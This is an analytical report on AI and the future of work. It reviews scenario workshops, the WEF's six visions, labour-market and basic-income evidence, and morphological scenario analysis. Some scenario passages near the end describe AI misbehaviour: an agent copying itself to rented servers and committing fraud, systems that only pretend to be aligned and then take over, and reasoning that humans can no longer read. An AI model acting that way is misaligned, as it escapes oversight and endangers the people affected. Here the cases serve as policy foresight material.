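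**Abundances and scarcities.** The groups first listed what would become plentiful in the new world and what would become scarce as a result. The internet, for instance, made information abundant and attention scarce. Masnick called this exercise a warm-up, but it also keeps participants from imagining a world in which nobody lacks anything. The new scarcities matter particularly for a project about work, because he thinks ideas for new jobs and businesses usually come from them. For example, if machines can write any letter in a second, a letter a friend spent an evening on may become more valuable.

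**A dashboard for society.** Next, each group chose the qualities that its society should try to maximise and ways to measure them. It then passed this dashboard to another group, which worked out how pursuing those goals could go badly wrong. For example, if a group measured "strong communities" by hours of volunteering, the other group might point out that a government could raise the figure by making volunteering compulsory. The exercise is meant to stop participants from assuming that good measurements mean people have good lives. It makes sense to have a different group do the criticism because people are usually slow to find faults in what they have just made.

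**Four headlines.** The groups then told the story of the last hurdle before the good future in four newspaper headlines. The first described the hurdle, the second a hopeful development, the third resistance to it and the fourth the final success. A group whose society shares the profits of automation could have written something like this:

1. "Three companies own half the world's robots"
2. "Forty countries agree on a robot tax"
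3. "Robot owners move their headquarters to sea"
4. "First robot dividend reaches a billion people"

This is the designers' main remedy for dullness. It also makes participants say how the good future comes about and, in the third headline, consider who would oppose it. But four headlines leave out nearly all of the mechanism. In my example, the format lets the group skip the most important question, which is what happened between the third and fourth headlines.

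**Institutions and an earthquake.** In the fourth exercise, on daily life, the groups described the essential institutions, organisations and social movements of their world and said whether people would still have jobs. Halfway through, the organisers announced a major earthquake that had injured or trapped millions of people and damaged infrastructure. The groups then had to assess how well their institutions coped.

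The earthquake is meant to keep the future from being perfect, and it can reveal real weaknesses. For example, if machines run the hospitals and the power fails, there may be nobody who still knows how to treat a broken leg. However, an earthquake comes from outside and usually makes people want to help each other, so it does not test the conflicts that this future would create, such as a government that stops paying the basic income to its opponents. It would be better to have another group study the society's weak points and then choose the shock, as with the dashboards.

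Ruth Hickin of the World Economic Forum designed the last exercise, in which each participant was assigned a person living in the future to play. Participants had time to think about how that person would see the world, and then discussed hard questions in character, such as what they owed society and whether they could find meaning in their lives.

This exercise is a useful check on the earlier ones, because a society can do well on every measure and still leave some people without a sense of purpose. But the participants were experts playing other people, and a professor who imagines being an unemployed driver may give the driver a professor's interests. A workshop could give some of its places to people who have lost their jobs to automation.

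### What such a workshop can show

Masnick, who helped design the workshop, judged it a striking success and described the feedback as astounding, but enjoyable workshops don't necessarily produce good scenarios. The design does deal well with the problem of dullness. Three of the five exercises include opposition, criticism or disaster, so a group that follows the instructions will find it hard to write about a perfect world.

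It handles the fixed ending less well. A group that saw no convincing way past its hurdle still had to write a fourth headline saying people had overcome it. So ninety experts can describe a good future without any of them believing it is likely, or even possible.

Organisers could fix this by allowing groups to leave the fourth headline blank. If six of 15 groups got stuck because they couldn't see how countries would agree on a tax, that would be one of the most useful results of the day, and nobody would learn it under the rules Masnick describes.

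A workshop can also give up the fixed ending. In July 2026, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and the Windfall Trust brought together 46 leaders from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations. According to the Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, the participants mapped two very different futures and worked backwards to actions worth taking in 2026 in either case. This approach is more useful for people who have to decide something soon than for finding out what kind of society people would want, which is why the Forum held its workshops.

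### From the slides to the six visions

Masnick's article describes the exercises in detail, and the slides preserved what the groups wrote. It is much harder to tell how those ideas became the six visions of the future in the published report. Neither Masnick nor Russell and Susskind explain who sorted the ideas, why there were six visions, or which ideas the team dropped.

*Positive AI Futures And How To Get There* (2021), an article about the report on the news site The Innovator, describes four of the six visions, each under three headings: the vision itself, what it would take, and the challenges. These headings match the three questions from the workshops almost exactly. But the dashboards, the earthquake and the invented people do not appear in that article or in the summaries by Russell and Susskind and Catenacci.

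It is also hard to tell how much the 14 economists changed the visions. Three of the six visions keep most people in paid work, even though the premise was that AI could do most of it. The workshop groups may have decided that society would choose to keep human jobs, or the economists may have doubted the premise when the team interviewed them later. The first would be a finding about what people want, and the second about what economists expect.

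A report organised by exercise avoids much of this uncertainty. The *Conference Report* on Threshold 2030, a workshop about AI and the economy, first describes the scenarios that the participants received. It then covers each of the three exercises (worldbuilding, economic causal models and forecasting) in a separate part, so readers can see which task produced which result. Such a report is less pleasant to read than six short visions, and a minister is less likely to finish it. Publishing the short visions with an appendix that traces each one back to its sources would serve both ministers and readers who want to check the origins.

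The public accounts don't show whether the participants endorsed the visions either. Russell and Susskind mention both agreement and "revealing clashes", but don't say how many participants supported each vision, so readers can easily assume more support than there was. The Innovator reported that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee helped compile the report, but neither is among the seven contributors Catenacci lists.

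Some organisers prevent this misunderstanding with a disclaimer. IT for Change's *Towards Regen AI* (2026), which grew out of a dialogue about fairer AI economies, names its participants and adds that this does not imply they endorse every position. The disclaimer protects the participants, but readers still don't know how many of them disagreed. The organisers could find out by sending every participant the finished visions and asking whether they would want to live in each future and whether they think we could get there.

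## Six hopeful futures for work and income

All six visions in the World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* assume that machines can do most of the work people do now. The visions differ in where people get their income and how they spend their days. Contributors named obstacles to each vision and proposed policies. For several visions, evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more consistent with the obstacles than with the future described.

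### Shared economic prosperity

In this vision, AI has made the world economy ten times larger and people everywhere share the gains. An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* takes ln 10 / ln(1 + *g*) years to become ten times larger.

| Annual growth | Years until the economy is ten times larger | Year reached, counting from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78 | 2104 |
| 5% | 47 | 2073 |
| 10% | 24 | 2050 |

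The world economy has grown by roughly 3 percent a year in recent decades. At that rate it would reach the target shortly after 2100 even if AI added nothing, so AI's contribution is to get there sooner. AI researchers' median estimate for when machines will outperform people at every task is 2047. Reaching the target by then would require average growth of almost 12 percent a year, which is faster than China grew even during its three decades of rapid growth.

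A larger economy can still leave most people no richer. The main obstacle, according to Catenacci, is that human skills may lose so much value that a few billionaires end up owning all the significant assets. Suppose wages make up 60 percent of the world's income today and 6 percent when the economy is ten times larger. Workers as a group would earn what they earn now, and the entire gain would go to the owners of land, companies and machines. Some executives expect a milder version of this. In a survey for the Forum's 2026 job scenarios, nearly 45 percent expected AI to raise profit margins and only 12 percent expected it to raise wages, according to Mexico Business News' *AI, Talent Trends Define Four Futures of Work by 2030*.

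The proposed policies include a global tax regime, better unemployment insurance and international institutions with the power to distribute the gains. Unemployment insurance is the easiest to introduce but would probably help least, because it replaces a wage for a limited time and is designed for workers who will find another job. The global measures fit the vision better, but countries with large AI companies would have to give up tax revenue to countries without them. The Innovator lists the difficulty of international cooperation among the challenges.

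### Realigned companies

In this future, large companies use AI for the good of humanity and don't dominate the economy or politics. Governments, companies and citizens steer the technology to strengthen democracies and improve online information.

The obstacle is what economists call superstar effects. A digital product costs almost nothing to copy, so the best one can take most of a world market, and its owner can turn the profits into political influence. The contributors proposed changing corporate ownership and updating antitrust law, which limits companies' market power.

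The vision needs both policies because they solve different problems. Antitrust law can split a giant company into rivals, but they may then automate even faster to beat each other. New owners, such as employees or a public foundation, can give a company better goals but leave it just as powerful.

It includes very little about how ordinary people would live, and it works better as a condition for the other visions than as a separate future. A government that cannot tax or regulate its largest companies will struggle to pay a basic income or discourage harmful automation.

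### Flexible labour markets

In the third vision, machines take over many existing jobs. People move into occupations that do not exist yet, with time and practical help from governments. Adults retrain as intensively as young people study, with a better safety net while they learn. The obstacle is that the people most likely to lose their jobs are often the least able to take the new ones.

In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate how large this problem could be in the United States. They think the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, which supports the hopeful half of the vision. But about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to move to new ones. The estimate ranges from six million to 16 million, depending on how fast firms automate and how this affects demand for labour.

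Only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining. More than 70 percent of the declining jobs are in the lower two fifths of the wage scale, mainly in office support, sales and transport. By contrast, about 60 percent of the growing jobs are in the upper two fifths, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Governments and employers could lower that barrier by dropping requirements that the work doesn't need.

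These projections don't show how many people would finish a course or find a job afterwards. A deeper problem is that retraining only works if machines still can't do the new job when the course ends. Somebody who started a two-year programming course in early 2024 would have found the occupation changed by graduation, because AI systems had gone from doing software tasks that take a person minutes to doing tasks that take more than a working day. If AI becomes able to do every task, as in the survey behind the Forum's report, it will be able to do the new jobs too. Flexible labour markets are therefore a more convincing picture of the next ten or twenty years than of the world after that.

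This vision also requires people to change jobs, which they rarely do at present. LinkedIn's *A New World of Work* (2026) reports more than 1.3 million new jobs worldwide, but it also reports that hiring is about 20 percent below its pre-pandemic level and that job changes are at their lowest in a decade.

### Human-centric AI

In the fourth vision, business leaders, computer scientists and policymakers reject excessive automation and choose technologies that increase the demand for workers, such as software that lets a nurse do some of a doctor's work. Inequality falls because employers still need people.

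One obstacle is that many countries tax labour more heavily than machines. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and the employer pays another $10,000 in taxes on that wage. A machine that does the same job costs $55,000 a year, with no such tax. The firm saves $5,000 a year by using the machine, even though the machine uses more of society's resources than the worker did. The contributors propose changing the tax structure to reward technologies that complement people, and taxing automation where necessary.

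Even under equal taxes, firms could automate too much. The International Monetary Fund's *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation* (2021) attributes this partly to employers ignoring the social disruption they cause. It gives self-checkout kiosks and automated customer service as examples of technologies that add little to productivity but may reduce employment and wages. According to Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* (2026), three economists add in a 2026 paper that replacing people looks cheaper to businesses and that an ideology rooted in science fiction has taken hold among AI developers. They still think AI can be good for workers.

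The case for restraint is strong for self-checkout kiosks and much weaker for an AI system that finds cures for diseases. A tax on automation would have to distinguish between the two. It would also have to distinguish technologies that replace workers from those that help them, which the Forum's contributors recognised is often impossible during development. The same program for drafting legal letters can let a law firm take on more clients or employ fewer lawyers, so taxing the reduction in staff might be more practical than taxing the software.

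### Fulfilling jobs

This vision also keeps people in work but focuses on the quality of their jobs. Machines do the dangerous and boring tasks, and people get safer, more varied jobs with more human contact. The obstacle is that AI could easily make jobs worse, for example if software monitors warehouse workers all day and sets their production targets. The contributors proposed stronger unions, more workers on company boards, and rules to protect people from exploitation by AI systems.

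The consultancy PwC analysed more than a billion job advertisements in 27 countries for its 2026 AI Jobs Barometer. The article *AI upends entry level job market demanding senior skills from day one* reports that jobs heavily exposed to AI are seven times more likely than less exposed ones to require skills such as leadership, empathy and critical judgement. Among entry-level jobs exposed to AI, those that require such skills grew by 35 percent between 2019 and 2025, while comparable jobs that had not changed shrank by 10 percent.

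On a hopeful reading, machines are taking over the dull part of the work, as the vision promises, but beginners also learned by doing that part. PwC's Pete Brown says that AI is removing routine work "that once acted as an apprenticeship". Job advertisements are also weak evidence about job quality, because an employer can demand empathy and judgement for a tedious and badly paid job. A better test would be to ask the same workers about their tasks, stress and freedom before and after their employer introduces AI.

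### Civic empowerment and human flourishing

In the last vision, people have much less need to work. A universal basic income covers their basic needs, and they find well-being in unpaid activities such as volunteering, exploration and self-improvement.

Catenacci compares this world to *Star Trek*, with no money and everything free. That does not fit well with a basic income, which would be useless if nothing had a price. Some things, such as houses by the sea and the attention of a famous violinist, would also remain scarce however good the machines were. The scenario is more coherent if people receive a basic income and still pay for things.

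The Forum's contributors feared that such a life could feel meaningless, that access to worthwhile activities would be unequal, and that people might lose interest in education. One of their answers was to attach conditions to the income, such as required education. It would then no longer be a universal basic income, which goes to everyone. Some authority would also have the power to decide which courses count and to stop paying people who skip them.

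### The dispute over work and basic income

Participants who welcomed the end of traditional jobs acknowledged that schools hardly prepare people to shape their own lives without economic pressure. Those who regarded a basic income as an admission of failure still needed to explain what people would sell once machines did all the routine physical and mental work.

Its answer was personal services, such as therapy, tutoring, life coaching and community-building. Russell and Susskind write that "we can still supply our humanity" but add that people would have to become much better at being human for these jobs to create real value.

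Machines may become good tutors and coaches, so this works only if enough customers want a human and will pay more for one. Those customers also need money. If a few people own all the machines and everyone else earns a living by coaching each other, the coaches' earnings depend largely on how much coaching the owners want to buy. The second camp's future therefore also requires some redistribution, and Russell and Susskind ask for a fair distribution of the gains whichever camp is right.

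Both positions still have defenders. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argued in a 2026 essay for full employment rather than cash payments, partly because workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* likewise rejects basic income and proposes a "people with purpose preference" in national policy.

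By contrast, Basic Income Earth Network's *The MOSAIC Model for Universal High Income* (2026) presents a funding plan whose two main mechanisms would capture about a quarter of the "AI dividend". Its designers think this would pay for a lower-middle-class income for everyone, even under very high unemployment. This is a model, not a trial, and it works only if AI produces a dividend of the assumed size. *AI 2040* also includes a citizen's dividend, paid to everyone.

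Part of the disagreement is over how people would live in the same material circumstances. In a blog post, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) discusses a writer named Unger, who imagines how an unsympathetic critic would describe Silicon Valley's future. In that description, people have no real job, live at home on a basic income and spend their time with AI companions and robots. Their material situation is almost the same as in the sixth vision. The difference is whether people use their freedom to run a theatre group or sit alone in front of a screen, which a basic income alone doesn't determine.

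*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy preferences of several groups, including members of the public. The other participants included 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, and 38 highly accurate forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

In another post, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives the exact proposals and some of the results. The retraining proposal offered up to $25,000 a year for up to two years to workers who lose their jobs to automation. It was supported by 71.8 percent of economists, 69.2 percent of AI experts, 76.3 percent of superforecasters and 78.5 percent of the public. Experts preferred such targeted measures, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a basic income.

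Cost may explain part of this difference. Retraining all 11 million workers in McKinsey's central estimate at the full $50,000 each would cost $550 billion, spread over several years. The basic income in the survey was $1,000 a month for every American adult. For about 270 million adults, that would cost more than $3.2 trillion a year, before any savings on other benefits.

Even so, $12,000 a year is below the American poverty line of about $16,000 for a person living alone, and it would not free most people from having to work. An expert who rejected this proposal might still favour a much higher income in a world where machines do nearly everything, so the survey does not settle the argument between the Forum's two camps.

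The non-profit OpenResearch, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest American trials of a guaranteed income. For three years, it gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000 people. It assigned people at random, so differences between the groups are good evidence of what the money did. According to results first published in 2024, those who got $1,000 worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group.

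This is a small reduction, and it counts against the fear that people stop working as soon as they receive money for nothing. But it is weak evidence about the sixth vision. The recipients knew the payments would end after three years, so giving up a career would have been risky. They also lived among people with jobs. Nobody has yet tested what happens to a town's clubs, schools and friendships when most of its adults have a permanent income and no employer needs them.

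### Which visions fit together

A report can combine several of the visions, but not all six. The table compares where most people's income comes from in each vision and how much automation the vision needs, since both affect which visions can be combined.

| Vision | Main source of income | Automation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared economic prosperity | Left open | Enough for a tenfold economy |
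| Realigned companies | Left open | Left open, but it must benefit people |
| Flexible labour markets | Wages from new occupations | Any amount, if new jobs keep appearing |
| Human-centric AI | Wages | Limited |
| Fulfilling jobs | Wages | Dangerous and boring tasks |
| Civic empowerment and human flourishing | Basic income | Most work |

The clearest conflict is between human-centric AI, which limits automation so that employers still need people, and civic empowerment, which relies on machines to do the work that people no longer do. Their taxes also conflict. Human-centric AI taxes automation to discourage it, so the tax raises less money the better it works, but civic empowerment needs a great deal of automation to tax because the revenue has to fund a basic income.

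Shared prosperity combines easily with civic empowerment, because an economy ten times as large makes a generous basic income affordable. It is unclear whether it also combines with human-centric AI. If limits on automation slow growth, people have to choose between keeping jobs and growing the economy tenfold. Brynjolfsson (2022) thinks they may not have to choose, because AI that augments people creates new products and abilities, and ultimately far more value than AI that only imitates them. He may be right about current technology, but his argument is harder to believe for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, since a human partner would have little left to add.

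Fulfilling jobs and human-centric AI support each other. Unions have power because employers need their members, and human-centric AI preserves that need. Brynjolfsson warns that as machines become better substitutes for people, workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. This is a serious problem for the sixth vision, because people who live on a basic income cannot go on strike. They need governments that keep paying even when the owners of the machines object. The sixth vision is therefore much safer in combination with the second, in which companies have less political power.

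A report can also avoid a conflict between visions by giving them different dates. For example, a country could protect jobs until 2040, while machines are still unreliable at many tasks, and introduce a full basic income later. But by 2040 many people would defend the taxes and laws that protect jobs, so the scenario would have to explain how the country repeals them.

A much shorter working week is another possibility. If everyone worked two days a week, people would keep the structure and bargaining power of a job and have most of the freedom the first camp wanted. This would not settle whether people who don't work at all should receive an income.

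### The missing white-collar jobs

Visions in which people keep paid work depend on employers still hiring. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on office careers in the United States. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019.

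White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the gap comes from reduced hiring, not from layoffs.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the years chosen for comparison. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier found a gap twice as large. He used only the years from 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9 percent a year. Employment in early 2026 was about 8 percent below that trend. The longer period in the November report includes the 2008 financial crisis, which probably explains much of the difference.

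Both figures compare employment with an extended trend, so they don't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that slows hiring. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Jobs & Hiring Trends Report* (2026) lists unsettled tariffs and falling immigration as further pressures on the labour market.

The timing also suggests that AI did not start the decline. Employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022 according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), and in April 2023 according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Few firms could have reorganised their offices around it within five months, and AI systems at the time could do only short tasks reliably.

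AI may well have contributed more later. Levanon points out that these sectors were back on their earlier trend by late 2022 and have fallen further behind it ever since. He argues that the gap should be narrowing if the cause were temporary. But a lasting slowdown in growth for any reason, such as fewer immigrants, would also widen the gap every year.

He has a stronger reply to the idea that technology firms are only correcting their earlier overhiring. The information sector accounts for only 246,000 of his three million missing jobs. That is partly because the sector is small, but finance and professional services are also about 8 percent short, which a correction limited to technology firms would not produce.

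Output in these sectors has kept growing while employment has shrunk, so each worker now produces more. AI doing some of the work could explain this, but so could firms having hired too many people in 2021 and then finding that they could manage without them. Some firms may also be cutting costs because they expect AI to help later, in which case AI would be a cause of the fall in employment without having done any of the work.

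The November report's best evidence for AI's role concerns entry-level jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This comparison is better evidence than a trend alone because interest rates affect both groups. Still, the change is modest. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20 percent of postings, they would now make up 18.4 to 19.4 percent. Industries that use a lot of AI may also differ in other ways, such as how much they overhired. A stronger study would compare similar firms in the same industry that adopted AI at different times.

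RAISE US has an interest in training. It exists to help workers train and change jobs, and two dozen large companies and philanthropies back it, according to Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). That is a reason to look more critically at any claim that training is the solution, but not to doubt the employment figures.

People aged 21 to 25 made up 15.0 percent of staff at large public technology companies in January 2023 and only 6.8 percent in July 2025, according to a count of more than 120,000 employees published by ABC17 News. The article treats this as a sign that AI is replacing entry-level work. However, about half of the people in a five-year age group would have passed the upper limit over those two and a half years. If the companies had stopped hiring young people and kept everyone they had, the share would have fallen to about 7.5 percent.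 The figure is therefore good evidence that these companies almost stopped hiring young people, but the cause could be AI, high interest rates or too much hiring in 2021.

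## Building a set of scenarios from uncertain factors

The employment figures don't show how fast AI will improve or how well workers will adapt to it. Any story about work in 2030 or 2040 needs an answer to both questions. The simplest way to build a set of scenarios is to take two uncertain factors like these, give each two possible outcomes, and combine the outcomes into four futures.

### Two factors, four futures

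The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) applies this method to the year 2030. Its two factors are the pace of AI progress and how many workers have the skills needed in an economy that uses AI widely.

| | Many workers have the skills | Few workers have the skills |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advances exponentially** | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
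| **AI advances gradually** | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

The two futures with a skilled workforce are better than the others, but neither is comfortable. In "Supercharged Progress", the world economy grows by almost 10 percent a year and some workers supervise hundreds of "digital employees", but wages plummet in most sectors. Displaced workers compete for jobs in care and hospitality, so pay falls there too, though more slowly. Welfare systems struggle to keep up.

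In the calmer "Co-Pilot Economy" scenario, people work in teams with AI, productivity grows faster than in the early 2020s, and the pay gap between middle-skilled and highly skilled workers narrows slightly. But the scenario begins with the collapse of an investment bubble, and people without good education or internet access fall further behind.

In the other two futures, employers automate because they can't find skilled staff. In "The Age of Displacement", technology takes over more than half of all tasks and unemployment rises sharply. In "Stalled Progress", AI does much less, but many displaced workers end up in less productive and less secure jobs.

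Four futures are easy to remember, and readers can see at once which factor makes the difference. However, the choice of factors also determines which policies the scenarios seem to favor. Because skills separate the better futures from the worse ones here, training appears to be the solution. If the Forum had chosen the ownership of AI companies as its second factor, the solution would have appeared to be tax and competition policy. "Supercharged Progress" shows the limits of training, since its workers are well prepared but most of them still earn less.

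The method also has no step for removing implausible combinations. Skills go out of date faster when AI advances exponentially, so a well-prepared workforce is hardest to achieve in the future where it is most needed. "Supercharged Progress" requires a radical redesign of education and training within about five years. It may be the least plausible of the four scenarios, but it gets as much space as the others.

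### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis allows for more factors and includes such a check. Users list every combination of the chosen factors, then remove the inconsistent or irrelevant ones.

Each additional yes-or-no factor doubles the number of possible futures, so nine factors give 2⁹ = 512, far too many to examine one by one. Checking pairs of factors is easier. Nine factors form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of answers, which makes 144 checks. If two answers cannot occur together, every future that contains both can be removed, which is a quarter of the original 512.

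The Centre for Future Generations used this method for its 2025 study of advanced AI, partly because Norwegian security planners had used it successfully. Its staff began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research. Twenty-five yes-or-no factors would have given more than 33 million combinations, so the staff cut the list to nine.

They looked for factors that were as independent of each other as possible. For example, they dropped a public backlash against AI because its main effect is to make other things, such as a treaty, more likely. They dropped job losses because these depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The published tables explain the choice for only 22 of the 25 factors.

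The nine remaining factors have unusually precise definitions. An "open-weight model" is an AI model that anyone can download and run, and "alignment" means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

| Factor | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably carries out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-paid to averagely paid office jobs |
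| Automated AI research | AI can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent disasters such as attacks that kill more than a million people |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI aligned even when people can no longer judge its work accurately |
| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
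| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ calculations |
| US–China arms race | Both governments have launched huge projects, for example worth over $10 billion, to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, restrict the most advanced AI under binding rules |

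Precise definitions let readers check later how each factor turned out. The first factor is nearly settled, since AI agents now often complete work that takes a skilled person more than a day. Anyone repeating the exercise today could treat that factor as fixed and halve the number of combinations.

None of the nine factors measures how well people live. Job losses were dropped early, and the published tables don't list income, health or free time as factors. A good future built from these factors is mainly one without a disaster, and the writer of the scenario has to add anything pleasant about it. A report on work in 2040 would need at least one factor about people's lives, such as whether those without jobs have a secure income.

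### From 512 combinations to 210

The think tank published four rules for excluding combinations but not how many combinations each rule removed. The table is a reconstruction made by applying the rules one after another.

| Excluded combination | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 512 |
| Arms race without automated AI research | 128 | 384 |
| Clear front-runner and narrow US lead, but no treaty | 48 | 336 |
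| Unsolved alignment without automated AI research | 56 | 280 |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | 70 | 210 |

The arms-race rule removes a quarter of the list. It rests on the assumption that governments would not make AI a top security priority unless AI was rapidly improving itself. This is debatable, because AI-controlled drones or cyberattacks could be enough to start an arms race.

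The front-runner rule involves three factors, so it removes an eighth of the remaining scenarios. An American company can't be a year ahead of everyone and also less than a year ahead of its best Chinese rival. But if a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, the best American developer would be behind, so its lead would be less than a year and both factors would count as "yes". The rule removes this future too, although it isn't contradictory. The think tank may have overlooked this, since it explains the rule by describing a narrow lead as one of at least a year, the opposite of its own definition.

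The alignment rule removes combinations in which AI research is not automated and alignment is unsolved. AI research is not automated in a third of the combinations left at this point, and alignment is unsolved in half of those, so the rule removes a sixth. The think tank reasoned that AI would probably be less capable without automated AI research, so whether alignment was solved would matter less. The rule is a sensible way to avoid writing two nearly identical scenarios.

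### How a hopeful future disappears

The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. The Centre says it did not exclude these futures on the grounds that they are unlikely.

Excluding these futures makes sense for officials preparing for emergencies, but it is a serious loss for a positive-future report. In them, a small country could run powerful AI cheaply in its own language without depending on a foreign company. A reader who finds no such future in the published set could easily conclude that the experts thought it impossible.

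The think tank did not make clear which combinations the rule removed. It wrote that it excluded open-weight models *without* misuse, but its notation paired open-weight models with *failed* guardrails, which suggests the opposite. The guardrails factor also doesn't fit the rule well, because it covers closed models and biological design tools but not open-weight models.

Both readings remove 70 combinations, but they differ in how many favourable ones they remove. A combination counts as favourable here if the guardrails hold, there is no arms race, and alignment is either solved or unimportant because AI research is not automated. Of the 280 combinations left before the final rule, 56 are favourable. All 56 remain if the think tank followed its notation, but only 28 remain if it followed its wording.

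These counts of combinations show that one editorial decision can halve the number of hopeful futures before anyone starts writing, though they don't measure how likely a good future is. Readers can notice this only because the think tank published its reasons. Other scenario makers should also publish their reasons, stating whether each excluded future was impossible, implausible or just less useful to their audience.

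### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The staff then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten draft narratives, so each narrative stood for roughly 21 combinations. They chose the situations they considered essential and asked whether changing one more factor would make a real difference to policymakers, but they had no fixed rule.

One of these situations was an escalating rivalry between the United States and China, with automated AI research, a narrow American lead and no treaty. In the reconstruction, 12 combinations fit this description, and alignment is solved in six of them. An arms race is much less dangerous if both sides can trust their own AI systems than if neither can. A single story can show only one of these variants, so the hopeful ones can also disappear at this stage.

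The staff wrote each draft year by year and sent the first version to 20 experts in September 2024. The experts came from universities, civil society and government. The think tank excluded people with direct ties to industry to keep commercial interests out. It borrowed from the Delphi method, but its experts also debated the drafts openly online. The think tank asked the experts whether the scenarios were plausible and what was missing, and asked specialists about topics such as biological weapons or Chinese AI.

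After the Chinese company DeepSeek and others released strong open-weight models, the staff also rewrote one ending of the fastest scenario to include more developers in more countries. They finished in April 2025 with five scenarios, each with two endings.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* introduces its five scenarios using only two factors, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. This makes the scenarios easier to follow, but it leaves out whether the AI systems are aligned, which matters most in the fastest scenario.

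### The better endings and what they cost

Four of the ten endings are clearly better than their counterparts. The think tank gave no probabilities, so this doesn't mean a good outcome has a 40 percent chance.

| Better ending | What goes well | What it costs | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bright winter | AI tools are cheap and useful, and most people have time to adapt | A stock market crash, failed start-ups and more cybercrime | AI improves after all, and criminals exploit an open-weight model |
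| The agent economy | Growth rises modestly, and Europe has a competitive AI company | Many office workers struggle | Five American companies become so powerful that they can put pressure on governments |
| Licensed utopia | A treaty keeps advanced AI safe, and the world economy grows by 7 percent a year | A few licensed companies gain great power, and unemployment rises in some regions | Safety research falls behind, and the US–China pause on releases starts to erode |
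| The cognitive revolution | People are healthier and richer, and most countries pay a basic income | People no longer understand or control the economy | The AI systems were only pretending to be aligned and take over |

The arms-race scenario has no good ending. It leads either to war or to a tense standoff between three blocs, in which governments severely restrict commercial AI.

The scenario "A bright winter" is hopeful because AI falls short of expectations. In 2027, a company spends a fortune training a new model that is only slightly better than earlier ones. Investors pull out, but the existing tools remain, and open-source alternatives keep them cheap. People get some of the benefits of open AI without the large-scale misuse, but only because the technology stays fairly weak.

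AI agents improved rapidly in 2026, contrary to the scenario, in which progress levels off that year and general-purpose agents still can't handle long tasks. A slowdown could still come later, but the scenario would need a new starting point.

In "Licensed utopia", an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and collects about $140,000, mostly through online fraud. The damage is small, but the incident shocks the public, and governments start to fund safety research together. In 2029, researchers find a way to detect whether an AI system is deceiving them, and six months later they have a robust method for preventing deception.

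Dozens of countries then sign a treaty that introduces licences for advanced AI and limits its capabilities. The countries review this limit every year and can raise it. To get a licence, companies must use standard alignment techniques and accept inspections. They also pay a 25 percent AI tax, which the countries share out according to population and development needs.

Governments could decide to introduce the licences and the tax, but they can't decide to have the scientific breakthrough. In the other ending, "Unstable pause", alignment research fails to keep up, partly because AI systems stop reasoning in language that people can read and because outside researchers have no access to the best models. Officials working towards "Licensed utopia" can therefore fund the research and give outsiders access, but they can't plan on success within six months.

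"The cognitive revolution" gives them even less guidance. It shares its entire history up to early 2030 with "Loss of control", in which AI systems seize power and the human population eventually shrinks to 220 million. The endings differ because the AI systems have different goals, which nobody in the story can identify in advance. Any policy that makes the better ending more likely would have to come before 2030, while developers could still slow down and test their systems properly.

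Even the better ending is open to dispute. In it, AI systems steer public debate, and many people withdraw from politics because they can no longer influence or understand what happens. Someone who cares mainly about health and prosperity might call this a good future, but someone who cares about self-government probably would not.

### The British scenarios of 2026

The Government Office for Science also combined morphological analysis with workshops. It built its scenarios from six critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome but could develop in unknown ways. It scores each one from 1 to 5.

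| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
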